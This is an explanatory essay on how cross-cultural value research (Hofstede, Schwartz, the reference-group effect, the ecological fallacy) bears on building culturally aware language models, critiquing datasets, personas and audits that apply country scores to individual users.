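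The next experiment tested people who knew both cultures, 27 Canadians who had taught English in Japan and 68 Japanese exchange students in Canada. Everyone completed the scale three times, once in its usual form, once comparing themselves with "most Japanese" and once with "most North Americans". Changing the comparison group produced larger differences in the expected direction. In the last study, people of different cultural backgrounds who lived in the same country, and so had more similar comparison groups, differed more in collectivism than people in different countries did.

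The experiment shows that the comparison group affects the ratings, but it is weaker evidence that the larger differences are the true ones. A Japanese student who compares herself with "most North Americans" has to imagine what they are like, and after six months in Canada she may still rely heavily on the stereotype. The professors know Japan far better, but they also had to judge what was typical, and scholars can share a popular belief. The last study is harder to explain this way, because nobody in it had to imagine a foreign group.

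Later evidence is mixed. *What do cross-national comparisons of personality traits tell us?* supports the reference group effect with data on conscientiousness. Behavioral and demographic signs of conscientiousness in a country matched other people's perceptions of the national character well, but didn't match how people rated themselves. However, in *What's Wrong With the Reference Group Effect in Cross-Cultural Research?*, Kusano and Jami (2025) looked at how people in many countries rate their own social and economic status, and found that people in richer countries rated themselves considerably higher. If people compared themselves only with their compatriots, the ratings should be unrelated to national wealth. Kusano and Jami conclude that researchers can take such ratings more at face value.

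Their result does rule out an effect strong enough to erase every difference. A weaker effect would still leave a correlation, just as half of the gap remains in the example above. Wealth is also easier to compare across borders than duty, because people see foreign living standards on television but rarely see how often foreigners defer to their parents.

### Was the common view of Japan ever right?

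The simpler explanation is that the questionnaires are correct and the stereotype is wrong. In 1999, Takano and Osaka reviewed studies of Japanese and American participants and found no consistent difference in collectivism. According to a summary by Heine and colleagues, Takano and Osaka argue that the idea of Japanese collectivism took hold between the Meiji Restoration of 1868 and the Second World War, when unusual circumstances pressed people to act together, and that it survived because observers noticed what confirmed it. The American psychologist David Matsumoto reached a similar result, also in 1999, but suggested that Japan had once been much more collectivist.

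In a new review in 2018, Takano and Osaka argued that neither the reliance on students nor the reference-group effect changes their conclusion. In his commentary on the review, *Time to rethink the common view*, Matsumoto (2018) calls their evidence irrefutable and urges psychologists to stop using the stereotype to explain how individuals differ. He admits using it that way in his own earlier work. The stereotype offers a quick explanation for almost any difference between a Japanese and an American sample, even if nobody has measured whether the participants were individualists or collectivists.

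"Irrefutable" is too strong because psychologists still disagree about what self-ratings measure. But Matsumoto limits his claim to individuals. He allows that American society may be individualist and Japanese society collectivist in their institutions, media and shared norms, which researchers would have to study directly. He also points out that Hofstede's own figures don't show Japan to be strongly collectivist. In a list of 83 countries and regions ranked by individualism, the United States came first and Japan 40th.

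If Heine and colleagues are right, a model trained on survey answers will underestimate how much Japanese and American users differ, but if Takano and Osaka are right, a model trained on the stereotype will assume a difference that doesn't exist. Neither view justifies the confident contrast in much of the alignment data, and the pooled results give developers no reason to treat Japanese and Chinese users alike.

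### One axis or several?

Pooled studies don't support the familiar view that individualism and collectivism are opposite ends of one scale. Across 46 countries, Oyserman and colleagues found almost no relationship between how far a country differed from the United States on individualism and how far it differed on collectivism (a Kendall's tau of 0.10, not significant). Knowing that Indians put more weight on duty than Americans, for example, doesn't help much in predicting how much they value independence.

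Latin America most clearly shows the problem with placing individualism and collectivism on a single axis. The region was more collectivist than the United States but no less individualist, and in more than half of its countries in the data, respondents scored higher than Americans on individualism. Many of these countries also scored higher on collectivism. Most of them contributed only one sample, so the figures for single countries are uncertain. Puerto Rico had two samples, and respondents in both scored higher than Americans on individualism. A single axis can't describe a person who insists on making her own way and also feels bound to support her parents. If a dataset labels her "collectivist", a model will learn to play down how much she values making her own way.

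Taras and colleagues (2013) ran seven tests on individual answers from 50 studies and on results from 149 publications, and found that whether individualism and collectivism are opposites can depend on the questionnaire, the sample and the level of analysis. Other researchers have stopped using the two poles. Matsumoto considers a 2016 study by Vignoles and colleagues the most comprehensive work on how people in different cultures see themselves. It describes the self along seven dimensions, which different cultures encourage to different degrees.

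A second approach keeps the single axis but measures countries on it again. The Culture Factor's newer individualism scores, which put Japan slightly above the United States, come from work by Michael Minkov, a collaborator of Hofstede's. New measurements can correct a country's position, but a single axis still can't represent a country that is high on both independence and duty.

Wong, Wang and Klann (2018), in *The emperor with no clothes*, observe that people still routinely label countries and racial groups individualist or collectivist, and that both concepts are common in psychology textbooks and intercultural training. Language models learn from text that uses these labels.

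### What a test of AI advice found about Japan

*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested whether the stereotype appears in AI advice. The study gave ten personal dilemmas to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which newer models have since replaced. In one, a student wants to leave a degree program that her parents chose and went into debt for. Others concern an arranged marriage, a dismissive doctor and a relative who is harming people.

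The dilemmas came from users in ten countries. For nine of the countries, each model received every dilemma in three versions: in the local language, in the local language with a sentence such as "I am from India", and in English with that sentence. (For Nigeria, the local language was also English.) The American version was in English and named no country. Two other language models rated the 840 answers from 1, strongly collectivist, to 5, strongly individualist. Jeripity Venkata then subtracted a benchmark from the World Values Survey for each country and dilemma. A positive result was supposed to mean that the advice was more individualist than the country's people.

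The average gap was +0.76, and the largest was +1.85, in Nigeria. Only Japan had a negative gap (−0.43), which appeared in all three models. Japan was the most individualist country in the study by this benchmark, averaging 4.07 compared with 3.52 for the United States. Jeripity Venkata concludes that the models carry an outdated stereotype of Japan as hierarchical and group-oriented.

The conclusion may be right, but these benchmarks can't establish it. They come from five survey questions, which the audit describes as measuring attitudes to authority, gender roles, divorce, obedience and religion. At least three of those descriptions are wrong. The "divorce" question asks whether greater respect for authority would be a good or bad change. The "authority" question asks about confidence in the government, and the "gender" question asks about confidence in universities.

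One strange effect is that the audit judges advice to the student with indebted parents by how much people in her country trust their government. Mexico gets the maximum score of 5.00 and China the minimum of 1.00, so the most suitable advice for a Mexican student would be strongly individualist because Mexicans have little confidence in their government. Jeripity Venkata asked another model, GPT-4o, to match the dilemmas to the five questions, and its matches were largely the same as his. This checks whether the descriptions fit the dilemmas, but not whether they fit the survey.

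Japan's lead also depends on only two of the five questions. It scores 5.00 on both religion and respect for authority, compared with 3.28 and 2.10 for the United States. On the other three, the United States averages 4.07 and Japan 3.46. Religion is a doubtful sign of individualism, because China scores 4.99 on it and a person without religion can still feel bound to her family.

The question about respect for authority is more relevant. In the World Values Survey, 80.6% of Japanese respondents said that greater respect for authority would be a bad thing, compared with 11% in Russia, where 51.4% called it a good thing. The Japanese result fits the small share of Japanese respondents who want children to learn obedience. But the question is about a change from the present, so people who think their society already has plenty of deference may object to more of it, while people who miss it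 may want it back. This makes the question especially prone to the reference-group effect.

The size of the gaps is doubtful too. According to Jeripity Venkata, the benchmarks span each question's full answer scale. If so, Japan's answers about authority would score about 4.6, and only a country where everyone said "bad thing" could score 5.00. The calculation probably used the lowest and highest country averages as the end points instead. A 5 would then mean "highest among the countries compared" for the survey but "strongly individualist advice" for the model, so the difference between the two scores would not be meaningful. This affects the overall gap of +0.76 as well as the result for Japan.

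The ratings of the advice don't depend on the benchmarks, and they are more informative. When the dilemmas were in English and the user named her country, answers to Japanese users averaged 3.50, the same as answers to Chinese users. Answers to Koreans averaged 3.77 and answers to Germans 4.40, while the American version averaged 4.23. So the models still gave Japanese users mildly individualist advice, but it was no more individualist than the advice they gave Chinese users, even though the pooled studies found a clear difference in collectivism between Americans and mainland Chinese and almost none between Americans and Japanese.

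Even this comparison has a weakness, because the two models that rated the answers also had access to each user's country. If they share the stereotype, they may have rated the same advice as more collectivist when it was meant for someone in Japan. Human raters who don't know the user's country could settle whether this happened.

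## How much do values differ between countries, and how much within them?

The pooled studies compared Americans with one other group at a time. To judge how much they can infer from a user's country in general, developers need a measure that covers many countries at once. Psychologists often use the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of a measure's total variance that lies between countries. An ICC of 0 would mean that every country had the same average, and an ICC of 1 that everyone within a country gave the same answer. For personal values, the main estimates range from about 0.01 to 0.20, so values vary far more within countries than between them.

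### What an ICC of 0.20 means

The formula is simple:

ICC = B / (B + W)

B is the variance of the country averages, and W is the variance of people's scores around their own country's average. Suppose a survey scores how much people value obedience. The country averages have a standard deviation of 1 point, and scores within each country have a standard deviation of 2 points. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so B = 1, W = 4 and the ICC is 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.20.

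Now take one country whose average is 1 point above the mean of all countries and another whose average is 1 point below it. The two averages are 2 points apart, which equals the standard deviation within each country, so Cohen's d is 1.0. For any two countries that lie one between-country standard deviation above and below the mean, the same reasoning gives:

d = 2√B / √W = 2√(ICC / (1 − ICC))

The last column of the table shows how often a random person from the higher-scoring country outscores a random person from the lower-scoring one, if the answers follow a bell curve.

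| ICC | d between the two countries | Person from the higher country scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.29 | 58% |
| 0.05 | 0.46 | 63% |
| 0.10 | 0.67 | 68% |
| 0.20 | 1.00 | 76% |
| 0.40 | 1.63 | 88% |

An ICC of 0.20 allows for differences between countries that a visitor might well notice. A chatbot that relied on those differences to judge individuals would still often be wrong, because in almost one in four pairs of people, the person from the "obedient" country cares less about obedience than the person from the other one. Most pairs of countries are also closer together than the pair in the example. If the country averages follow a bell curve too, two countries picked at random are on average about 1.1 between-country standard deviations apart instead of 2. With an ICC of 0.20, that makes d about 0.56 and lowers the chance that the person from the country with the higher average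 cares more about obedience from 76% to about 65%.

### How much country explained in Hofstede's data

Hofstede analyzed eight of his IBM questions and found highly significant differences between countries on all of them. He took this to justify averaging the answers by country. But even a tiny difference can be statistically significant if the sample is large enough. *Multi-Level Issues in International HRM* (Wright and Van de Voorde, 2007) explains this in its account of a reanalysis by Gerhart and Fang.

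Hofstede's test used the F statistic, which compares the variation between country averages with the variation that chance alone would produce. If every country has n respondents, the ICC is (F − 1) / (F − 1 + n). With 500 respondents per country, an F of 11 would be overwhelming evidence that the countries differ, but the ICC would be 10 / 510, or about 0.02.

When Gerhart and Fang converted Hofstede's published results in this way, country explained between 1% and 12% of the variance in answers to the eight questions, with a median of 2% and a mean of 4%. Another account gives the range as 1% to 7% and Hofstede's own figure as 4.2%. With an ICC of 0.04, the odds in the table would be about 61%. Gerhart and Fang found similar shares in three other sets of results, including 1.5% to 4.4% in the figures Oyserman and colleagues reported.

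These numbers probably understate the differences between countries somewhat, because single survey questions contain a lot of random error, which counts as variance within countries. Sampling IBM employees could bias the result in either direction. Employees of one company tend to have similar jobs and schooling, which reduces the variance within countries, but the company may also hire similar people everywhere, which reduces the variance between countries.

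### What "80% within countries" refers to

A much larger analysis, *Does Country Equate with Culture?* (Taras, Steel and Kirkman, 2016), combined 558 studies that used Hofstede's questionnaire or a compatible one. It covered four of his dimensions and sorted the samples into 32 countries and regions. It found a higher share of the variance between countries, 16% to 21% depending on the dimension, which left about 80% within them.

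Each data point in the analysis is the average of a whole sample. If a study reports the mean answer of 200 Korean nurses, the analysis leaves out the differences among those nurses. It only captures differences within Korea between samples, such as nurses and engineers, or a sample from 1985 and one from 2005. Averaging removes most of the variation among individuals, so the country share for individuals is probably well below 16%. Taras and colleagues conclude that national averages are poor estimates of an individual's values, and the 80% figure, if anything, understates their case. They call for a new dataset with answers from individuals in many countries and walks of life.

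They also tested whether other groupings explained more of the variance in values than country did. They sorted the samples into seven occupational groups, such as students, clerks and top managers. Occupation explained about half of the variance in power distance, which is how far people accept unequal power as normal. This was more than country explained, and the same was true for individualism. Country explained more of the variance in what Hofstede calls masculinity, a preference for competition and success over care and quality of life (18.5% against 12.8% for occupation). Socioeconomic status gave results similar to occupation, but they had inferred it largely from occupation. Age and gender explained almost nothing.

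Taras and colleagues rank occupation above country even for masculinity, because occupation had the higher F statistic (18.3 against 6.2). Ranking them this way is questionable, since F tends to be higher when a grouping has fewer categories. Gerhart (2008), in *How Much Does National Culture Constrain Organizational Culture?*, calls it a mistake to use F as a measure of effect size. Still, it is striking that seven occupations account for anywhere near as much of the variation in masculinity as 32 countries and regions do.

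The researchers also grouped the samples by national characteristics, including wealth, corruption and economic freedom. Several of these groupings seemed to explain more of the variance than country did, and economic freedom accounted for nearly half of the variance in power distance. This is puzzling, because a grouping that keeps each country whole can hardly explain much more than the countries do separately. This may be partly because countries could move between groups as they became freer or richer over the decades. The analysis had also merged some countries into regions, such as the Arab countries, which hides differences among them. These findings are better evidence about why countries differ than about whether country matters.

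In a further analysis, Taras and colleagues used a statistical procedure to find the groups. Four groups were enough for individualism, and they differed mainly in wealth, both personal and national, with poorer people more collectivist. They suggest that a Manhattan lawyer's work values may be closer to those of a lawyer in Shanghai than to those of a construction worker a few blocks away. They didn't compare such people directly, and they exclude language, food and traditions from the claim. But if they are right, a chatbot could learn as much about the Japanese user's values from her job and income as from her nationality.

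### Language groups and a comparison with personality

There is no accepted threshold for how much variance culture must explain before it "determines" values. *Examining Variability in Values Attributed to Culture* therefore used personality as a benchmark, assuming that culture does not determine personality. Among 144,857 workers in 31 language groups, language group explained 7% to 17% of the variance in the value dimensions and 3% to 12% in the personality dimensions, with no significant difference between values and personality.

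The study concludes that its data don't support the idea that culture strongly determines values. But the benchmark makes the differences between groups look smaller than they are. With 17% of the variance between language groups, two groups one standard deviation above and below the mean would differ by d = 0.9, which is large by Cohen's labels. Culture may also affect personality, or at least how people answer questions about it, and translation may have changed both questionnaires.

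These figures matter for CultureLLM and CulturePark because both define cultures by language. Even at the top of the range, 83% of the variance is among people who share a language. A model that gives one answer for "Arabic culture" captures none of that variance.

Culture could also affect how variables are related. For example, job satisfaction might go along with good performance in one culture but not in another. Field, Bosco, Kraichy and colleagues (2021) examined this in *More alike than different?* using metaBUS, a database of more than a million published findings in applied psychology. For 136 pairs of variables, they tested how far six ways of classifying cultures, including those of Hofstede, Schwartz and GLOBE, explained the variation in findings between studies.

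Culture accounted for about 5% to 7% of the variation in research findings, whichever classification was used. Most of the variation was sampling error. Correlations differed between cultures by 0.05 to 0.07, so a correlation of 0.30 in one culture might be 0.24 in another. The ICCs for values measure a different kind of variation. An ICC of 0.06 for obedience would mean that 6% of the variation in how much people value obedience lies between countries. The result therefore gives developers a reason to doubt that advice about work needs a different psychology for every country, but it doesn't show how far people in those countries agree on what matters.

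### Which values and questions divide countries most

An average over many values can hide the few on which countries really differ. Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, looked for them in three datasets that measure values in different ways:

- the Schwartz Value Survey, with 41,968 students and teachers in 67 countries
- Schwartz's short portraits, with representative samples of 42,359 people in 19 European countries
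- the World Values Survey, with representative samples of 84,887 people in 62 countries

Fischer and Schwartz (2011) found more consensus than disagreement about values across countries. People nearly everywhere gave high importance to values connected with autonomy, close relationships and competence, and people within each country tended to agree about them. A value can distinguish a national culture only if people within a country agree on it and countries differ. Only conformity values looked like good candidates. The study concludes that the data refute strong claims that culture determines values, and this carries extra weight because Schwartz has spent decades comparing the values of nations.

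The Japanese user's dilemma also involves conformity, so her country may be more informative about this question than about most others. The stereotype could still be wrong about the direction, since so few Japanese respondents want children to learn obedience.

The reference-group effect would make the ICC too low. Fischer and Schwartz ruled out both this effect and differences in how people use answer scales as explanations for their results, which counts against Heine and colleagues' argument.

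The share of variation that lies between countries also depends on whether people describe themselves or their society. Gerhart expects more disagreement within a country when researchers ask about people's own values. Respondents who describe their country may instead report what they think is typical, or even a stereotype, and people from the same country often share stereotypes. An alignment project that asks annotators what "people here" would prefer is therefore likely to find less disagreement within a country than one that asks annotators for their own preferences.

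The share of variance that country explains differs widely even within one project, GLOBE. Gerhart reanalyzed its results for organizations, in which managers had described the practices of their own workplaces. Country explained 23% of the variance between organizations on average. The figure was highest for planning for the future (39%) and lowest for the two kinds of collectivism (10% and 9%), the contrast that alignment data uses most. These figures are based on each organization's average, so the shares for individual managers would probably be lower.

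The share of variance explained by country is also an upper limit for the effect of national culture, because countries differ in laws, wealth and institutions too. Gerhart found that GLOBE's national culture scores accounted for 6% of the variance, compared with 23% for country. In another study he reviewed, of organizations in the United States, Brazil and India, country explained about 1% of the variance in organizational values. Only about a fifth of the organizations had a culture that clearly matched the national one.

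Questions about religion and sexuality can produce far larger differences between countries. In 2019, the Pew Research Center asked people in 34 countries whether society should accept homosexuality and whether a person must believe in God to be moral. The split of answers in some countries was nearly the reverse of the split in others. The table compares these results with those for questions from the World Values Survey. For a yes-or-no question in two equally weighted countries, the share of variance between the countries is (d/2)² / [p(1 − p)], where d is the difference between the proportions who say yes in each country and p is the average of those proportions.

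| Answer | Countries compared | Proportion giving it | Variance between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children should learn independence | Japan, United States | 60%, 56% | 0.2% |
| Children should learn obedience | Japan, United States | 3%, 21% | 8% |
| Children should learn good manners | Japan, United States | 84%, 52% | 12% |
| More respect for authority would be bad | Japan, Russia | 81%, 11% | 49% |
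| Society should accept homosexuality | Sweden, Nigeria | 94%, 7% | 76% |
| Belief in God is necessary to be moral | Sweden, Indonesia | 9%, 96% | 76% |

The last three pairs are extreme cases, and the share of variation that lies between countries would be lower across all the countries in the surveys. But they show that variation within countries is not always larger than variation between them. Knowing only that one chatbot user is Swedish and another Nigerian is enough for a good guess about which is more likely to accept homosexuality. For views on children's independence in Japan and the United States, a user's country is practically useless as a guide. The largest gaps are in opinions on specific subjects, whereas Schwartz's values are general goals, and people can share a goal while disagreeing about what it requires.

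### North and south in China

Some differences within a country are between regions, not just between individuals. One of the best-known examples comes from China, which much alignment data represents as a single collectivist culture. *Large-Scale Psychological Differences Within China Explained by Rice Versus Wheat Agriculture* (Talhelm et al., 2014) proposed that farming had shaped how people think. Southern China traditionally grew rice and the north grew wheat. Paddy rice needs irrigation and a lot of labor, so neighbors had to coordinate, while wheat farmers could manage more on their own.

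The researchers tested 1,162 Han Chinese students at six sites. In one task, students drew themselves and their friends as circles. Students from wheat areas drew their own circle about 1.5 millimeters larger than their friends' circles, while students from rice areas drew everyone about the same size. In another task, students chose which two of three things belonged together, such as a train, a bus and tracks. Students from rice areas more often paired things that work together, like the train and the tracks, a choice psychologists associate with more collectivist cultures.

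These results don't prove that farming is the cause, since the north and south also differ in climate and history, and the tasks don't measure values directly. The regional difference is real, but there is still a national difference, since Americans in earlier research inflated their own circles by about 6 millimeters, far more than either Chinese group. Even so, a dataset whose Chinese annotators were all recruited in Beijing could produce different results from one whose Chinese annotators were all recruited in Guangzhou.

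Splitting China into two cultures would only partly solve the problem. Taras and colleagues point out that smaller regions may be more uniform internally but also tend to resemble one another more. Regional reports also often omit how much people within each region differ, which is the same mistake made with countries. Grouping people by region can also miss sharp differences between those who live close together. Taras and colleagues quote the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who flew 5,000 miles to study differences in moral judgment and then found more of them in a poor neighborhood next to his own university.

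### Country against fifteen social factors

With data on individuals, researchers can test country directly against other social factors that might replace it. Wightman and colleagues compared country with fifteen such factors, including education, income, occupation, religion, gender, generation and time spent online. They used the alignment scores of 50,116 respondents to the European Social Survey of 2023 and 2024.

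However, the scores measure a person's agreement with a language model, not the person's values. If a model answers 5 on a scale from 0 to 10, a person who answers 2 and a person who answers 8 are equally close to it, even though they disagree strongly with each other. The country shares in this study are therefore not ICCs for values, and they change with the model even when the respondents stay the same.

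The researchers put each question to ten models 20 times, took each model's most common answer and kept the 45 questions that all ten had answered. They predicted every respondent's alignment score from country alone, from the fifteen factors alone and from both. They tested these predictions on people whose data they had not used to make them.

Country alone explained between 15% and 22% of the variance in agreement with eight of the ten models. The exceptions were Mistral Large (7.3%) and Claude Opus 4.6 (27.8%). Adding the social factors raised the share to between 27.8% (DeepSeek V4) and 42.8% (Claude Opus 4.7), leaving more than half of the variance unexplained for every model.

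Average scores also differed more between countries than between social groups. Swedes were closest to the models and Bulgarians furthest away, with a gap of 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. The widest gap for any social factor was 0.051, between religious denominations, and the gap between men and women was below 0.01.

Country seems to be more than a rough substitute for class and education. Swedes might be closer to the models because more of them are, for example, well educated or not religious. To check this, Wightman and colleagues reweighted the respondents so that each country had roughly the same social makeup as the whole sample. This hardly brought the countries closer together. For Claude Opus 4.6, the standard deviation of the country averages fell only from 0.0315 to 0.0294. The reweighting was imperfect, especially for religious denomination, and countries may differ in factors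 that the survey did not record.

It also complicates the conclusion of Taras and colleagues that other groupings work better than country. The two analyses may disagree partly because they measure different outcomes, one work values and the other agreement with a model on a wide range of questions. A test within Europe is also narrower than a worldwide one. The social factors seemed to work in much the same way across Europe, since allowing them to interact with one another and with country improved the predictions only a little.

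When Wightman and colleagues used only the 21 portraits based on Schwartz's theory, the share of variance explained by country fell sharply for the GPT, DeepSeek and Mistral Medium models, to well below the share explained by the social factors. Claude Opus 4.6 was the clear exception, as country still explained far more of the variance than the social factors did.

Wightman and colleagues suggest that the wider set of questions captures a country's political climate and media as well as personal values. It covers issues such as climate change, European unification and women's rights, and people in the same country follow the same debates and live under the same laws on these issues. The portraits cover general aims, such as being independent or treating everyone equally. A Swede and a Bulgarian may both care about equality but disagree about whether gay couples should be allowed to adopt.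 Leaving out the opinions would hide an important disagreement, so the researchers don't regard either definition of values as more correct. But a developer who collects opinions on public issues and labels them "cultural values" will probably make countries look further apart than one who asks people what they want in life.

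## What goes wrong when country scores are applied to persons?

Applying a country score to a person can produce two different errors. Hofstede's power distance scale illustrates both. Under the VSM 2013 formula, a country's score rises if respondents say that subordinates are often afraid to contradict their boss. It also rises if respondents care little about being consulted by their own boss. (Two other questions count as well.)

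If a chatbot assumes that a user accepts unequal power because her country scores high on accepting it, it is treating the country's average as her own view. Hofstede and Minkov (2013) call this stereotyping in the *Values Survey Module 2013 Manual*. Such guesses are wrong more often when people within a country differ more, and on most values they differ a lot.

Suppose an employee tells a chatbot that people in her office are afraid to contradict the boss, and the chatbot concludes that she doesn't mind not being consulted. Fear of contradicting the boss and acceptance of not being consulted may go together when researchers compare countries, but an employee who sees fear around her may want to be consulted all the more. Treating a relationship between country averages as a relationship between traits in persons is the ecological fallacy in the strict sense. Hofstede and many others also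 use the name for stereotyping, which assumes that a person matches her country's average, but the two errors need different remedies. A chatbot can reduce stereotyping by treating the average as an uncertain guess about the person, but that doesn't help if it is wrong about which traits go together.

### Illiteracy in the 1930 census

The standard demonstration concerns illiteracy rather than values. In *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals*, Robinson (1950) used the 1930 United States census to calculate each correlation with illiteracy at three levels: all persons aged ten and over, the 48 states, and the Census Bureau's nine regions.

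| Correlation of illiteracy with | Persons | 48 states | Nine regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being Black | 0.203 | 0.773 | 0.946 |
| Being born abroad | 0.118 | −0.526 | −0.619 |

About 16% of Black Americans and 3% of white Americans were illiterate, so the great majority of both groups could read. A reader who saw only the regional figure for race could wrongly conclude that race almost determined whether someone could read.

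For immigrants, inferring individual illiteracy from state figures gets even the direction wrong. About 10% of immigrants were illiterate, compared with 3% of people born in the United States, yet states with more immigrants had lower illiteracy rates. The likely reason is that immigrants tended to settle where the native-born population was better educated.

Group percentages can mislead this badly because they don't show which members of the group have which traits. In New England, 76,000 people were Black and 244,000 were illiterate. Those totals would be the same whether all 76,000 Black residents were illiterate or none were. About 4,000 of them were, a number nobody could have worked out from the totals.

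### How a correlation splits into two parts

Robinson also gave the exact relationship between the three correlations involved. Rearranged and written with the intraclass correlation, it is:

r = √(ICC₁ × ICC₂) × r_between + √((1 − ICC₁) × (1 − ICC₂)) × r_within

Here r is the correlation across all persons, r_between is the correlation between the country averages, and r_within is the typical correlation among people in the same country. ICC₁ and ICC₂ are the shares of each trait's variance that lie between countries.

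Take the two power distance questions again, with invented numbers. Suppose 15% of the variance in each answer lies between countries. Across countries, reports of fear and indifference to being consulted correlate at 0.8. Within countries, people who report more fear care slightly more about being consulted, so the correlation is −0.1. Then:

r = 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × (−0.1) = 0.12 − 0.085 = 0.035

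A strong correlation between countries can almost vanish across persons. If only 15% of the variance lies between countries, the correlation between countries gets a weight of only 0.15 in the correlation across all persons. If a researcher knew that the correlation between countries was 0.8 but didn't know the correlation within countries, the correlation across all persons could be anywhere from −0.73 to 0.97. For Hofstede's own IBM questions, country explained a median of 2% of the variance, so even a perfect correlation between countries would add only about 0.02 to the correlation across persons.

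The problem is even worse for a chatbot that already has the user's country, because it must then compare her with her compatriots. The relevant figure is the −0.1 within countries, so if she reports fear in her office, the country-level pattern points in the wrong direction.

Under the formula, country-level and person-level correlations can also match. If two traits have the same ICC and correlate at 0.5 both between and within countries, they will also correlate at 0.5 across all persons. Robinson thought this almost never happened, partly because he assumed that correlations within areas are never larger than the correlation in the whole population. His own figures for immigrants contradict that assumption, since by his formula the correlation within regions must have been higher than the 0.118 in the whole population. Researchers therefore have to check whether the levels match for each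 pair of traits.

The opposite mistake, called the reverse ecological fallacy, is to infer a pattern among groups from a pattern among persons. For example, immigrants were more often illiterate, but states with many immigrants did not have more illiteracy. A psychologist commits this fallacy if she finds that certain values go together in individuals and assumes, without checking, that they form a dimension on which countries differ.

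Studying only individuals can also hide group-level causes. A team at the Harvard School of Public Health reanalyzed Robinson's data and, according to Harvard Medical School, did not dispute his calculations but objected to the overemphasis on individual data that followed from them. A child's chance of learning to read in those years depended partly on the schools her state provided.

### Do values go together in the same way at both levels?

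Hofstede never claimed that his dimensions describe individuals. In the manual for their VSM 2013 questionnaire, Hofstede and Minkov compare societies to forests and individuals to trees, and argue that the same terms can't describe both. They chose the four questions for each dimension because countries' average answers to them usually rise and fall together. Individuals' answers can correlate very differently, and Hofstede and Minkov think those correlations produce dimensions of personality. They conclude that the questionnaire can't be used to score a single person.

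The arithmetic supports them. One step on one of the individualism questions changes the score by 35 points. Before the constant is added, one person's score could fall anywhere from −280 to 280, while country scores normally span about 100 points. The *Contact* page of Hofstede's official website compares the scores to an average age, which a group has but a person does not. The warning has evidently had limited success, because Gert Jan Hofstede (2018) begged readers to spread the message that the questionnaire isn't meant for individuals when he announced a translation of it in *VSM 2013 now also in Slovenian*.

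The dimensions can fail even for groups smaller than countries. When Hofstede and his colleagues studied 20 organizations in two countries, answers to the questions behind the national dimensions didn't correlate as they do across countries. Hofstede and Minkov therefore rule out using the dimensions to compare companies or occupations, but in some cases allow comparisons between men and women or successive generations.

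Venaik and Brewer (2013), in *Critical issues in the Hofstede and GLOBE national culture models*, extend the criticism to GLOBE. They argue that both projects average answers to questions that are unrelated among individuals and form no valid scale for persons or organizations. They wrote for marketing researchers, who want to know what individual customers will buy, and doubt that national scores help much with this. A developer who wants to know how to advise an individual user has much the same problem.

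The clearest evidence about individualism comes from *Cultural differences are not always reducible to individual differences* (Na, Grossmann and colleagues, 2010). The study used ten measures of whether people see themselves as independent or as tied to others, and ten measures of thinking style. The measures distinguished groups as expected, but the correlations between them among individuals were negligible. A person who scored as interdependent on one measure was hardly more likely to do so on another. One group can therefore be more collectivist than another on average even if few of its members are collectivist on every measure.

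Schwartz's values are the best counterexample. Fischer, Vauclair and colleagues (2010), in *Are Individual-Level and Country-Level Value Structures Different?*, found that his values were arranged in broadly similar, though not identical, ways among persons and among countries. This makes sense for some of the conflicts in his circle, since it is hard for either a parent or a school system to give top priority to both obedience and independence. Researchers still often keep the levels apart. Ralston, Egri and colleagues (2011), for example, scored the same survey answers from 50 societies separately for individuals and for societies.

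Taras and Steel challenge several "commandments" of cross-cultural research, including the idea that moving between country and individual levels of analysis leads to the ecological fallacy. The Schwartz data show why this idea is too strong as a blanket rule. But checking whether the exception applies requires answers from individuals, which a developer with only a table of country scores does not have.

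### Labels and personas built from averages

Labeling alignment data with country-level dimensions introduces the ecological fallacy. Marking a single debate claim as "collectivist", as the models did with the one about mandatory organ donation, assumes that people who agree with it also hold the other attitudes that the dimension combines. Even if each attitude is more common in collectivist countries, the people who support mandatory donation may not be the ones who defer to their parents.

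Personas have the same problem, and it gets worse with each added trait. Each persona that Dang and colleagues used was meant to be an ordinary citizen and combined a country's average answers to ten questions. Suppose half the people in a country give the typical answer to each question, and the answers are unrelated. Only about one person in a thousand would then match the persona on all ten.

*Don't Box Me In* (2026) uses country scores more cautiously to adapt conversations. It represents each country or region by its scores on Hofstede's six dimensions and treats them as "soft style indicators" instead of fixed facts about identity. This reduces stereotyping because the model can depart from the average. But the method still bundles traits together, since even a weak hint of "high power distance" implies that the person the model is talking to combines acceptance of hierarchy, fear of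 the boss and indifference to being consulted.

*The Culture Within* (2026) does the reverse, applying a theory about individuals to descriptions of countries. To build a test called CultureLens, the researchers had DeepSeek-V4-Pro extract norms of behavior from country profiles in the Cultural Atlas, an online reference work. The model turned each norm into a scenario with two possible responses, one that follows the norm and one that contradicts it. It also assigned each norm one or more of 19 values from a refined version of Schwartz's theory of what motivates individuals.

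Schwartz's values are safer to apply to individuals than Hofstede's dimensions, because Schwartz's values have a similar structure at the country and individual levels. But giving a norm a label such as "conformity" assigns one motive to everyone who follows it, when their motives may differ. If young people in a country are expected to greet their elders first, one may do so out of respect for tradition, another out of affection for his grandmother, and a third to avoid a scolding.

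### Can a language model take Hofstede's questionnaire?

Hofstede's questionnaire has become a popular way to compare language models with national cultures. Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, gave the 2013 version (VSM 2013) to eight models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-V3.1. Each model answered both without any mention of a country and with cultural prompting (an instruction naming a country or culture) for China, France, India, Iran, Japan and the United States. The researchers treated each of the 56 combinations of model and prompt as a population. They collected 50 completed questionnaires from each, with the randomness setting at its maximum to imitate the variety of a human population.

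They then averaged the answers, calculated the six scores and added up their distances from a country's published scores. Without cultural prompting, five of the eight models were closest to the United States. With it, seven models moved closer to the requested countries overall. Every model told to be French was closer to the United States than to France.

The number of questionnaires follows Hofstede and Minkov's manual, which recommends samples of 50 and advises against fewer than 20. But the manual assumes that each questionnaire is answered by a different person. Fifty answers from one model are repeated draws from the same probabilities. More draws give a better estimate of those probabilities, but they don't add respondents. Raising the model's randomness setting makes its answers vary more, but doesn't make that variation resemble the disagreements among French people.

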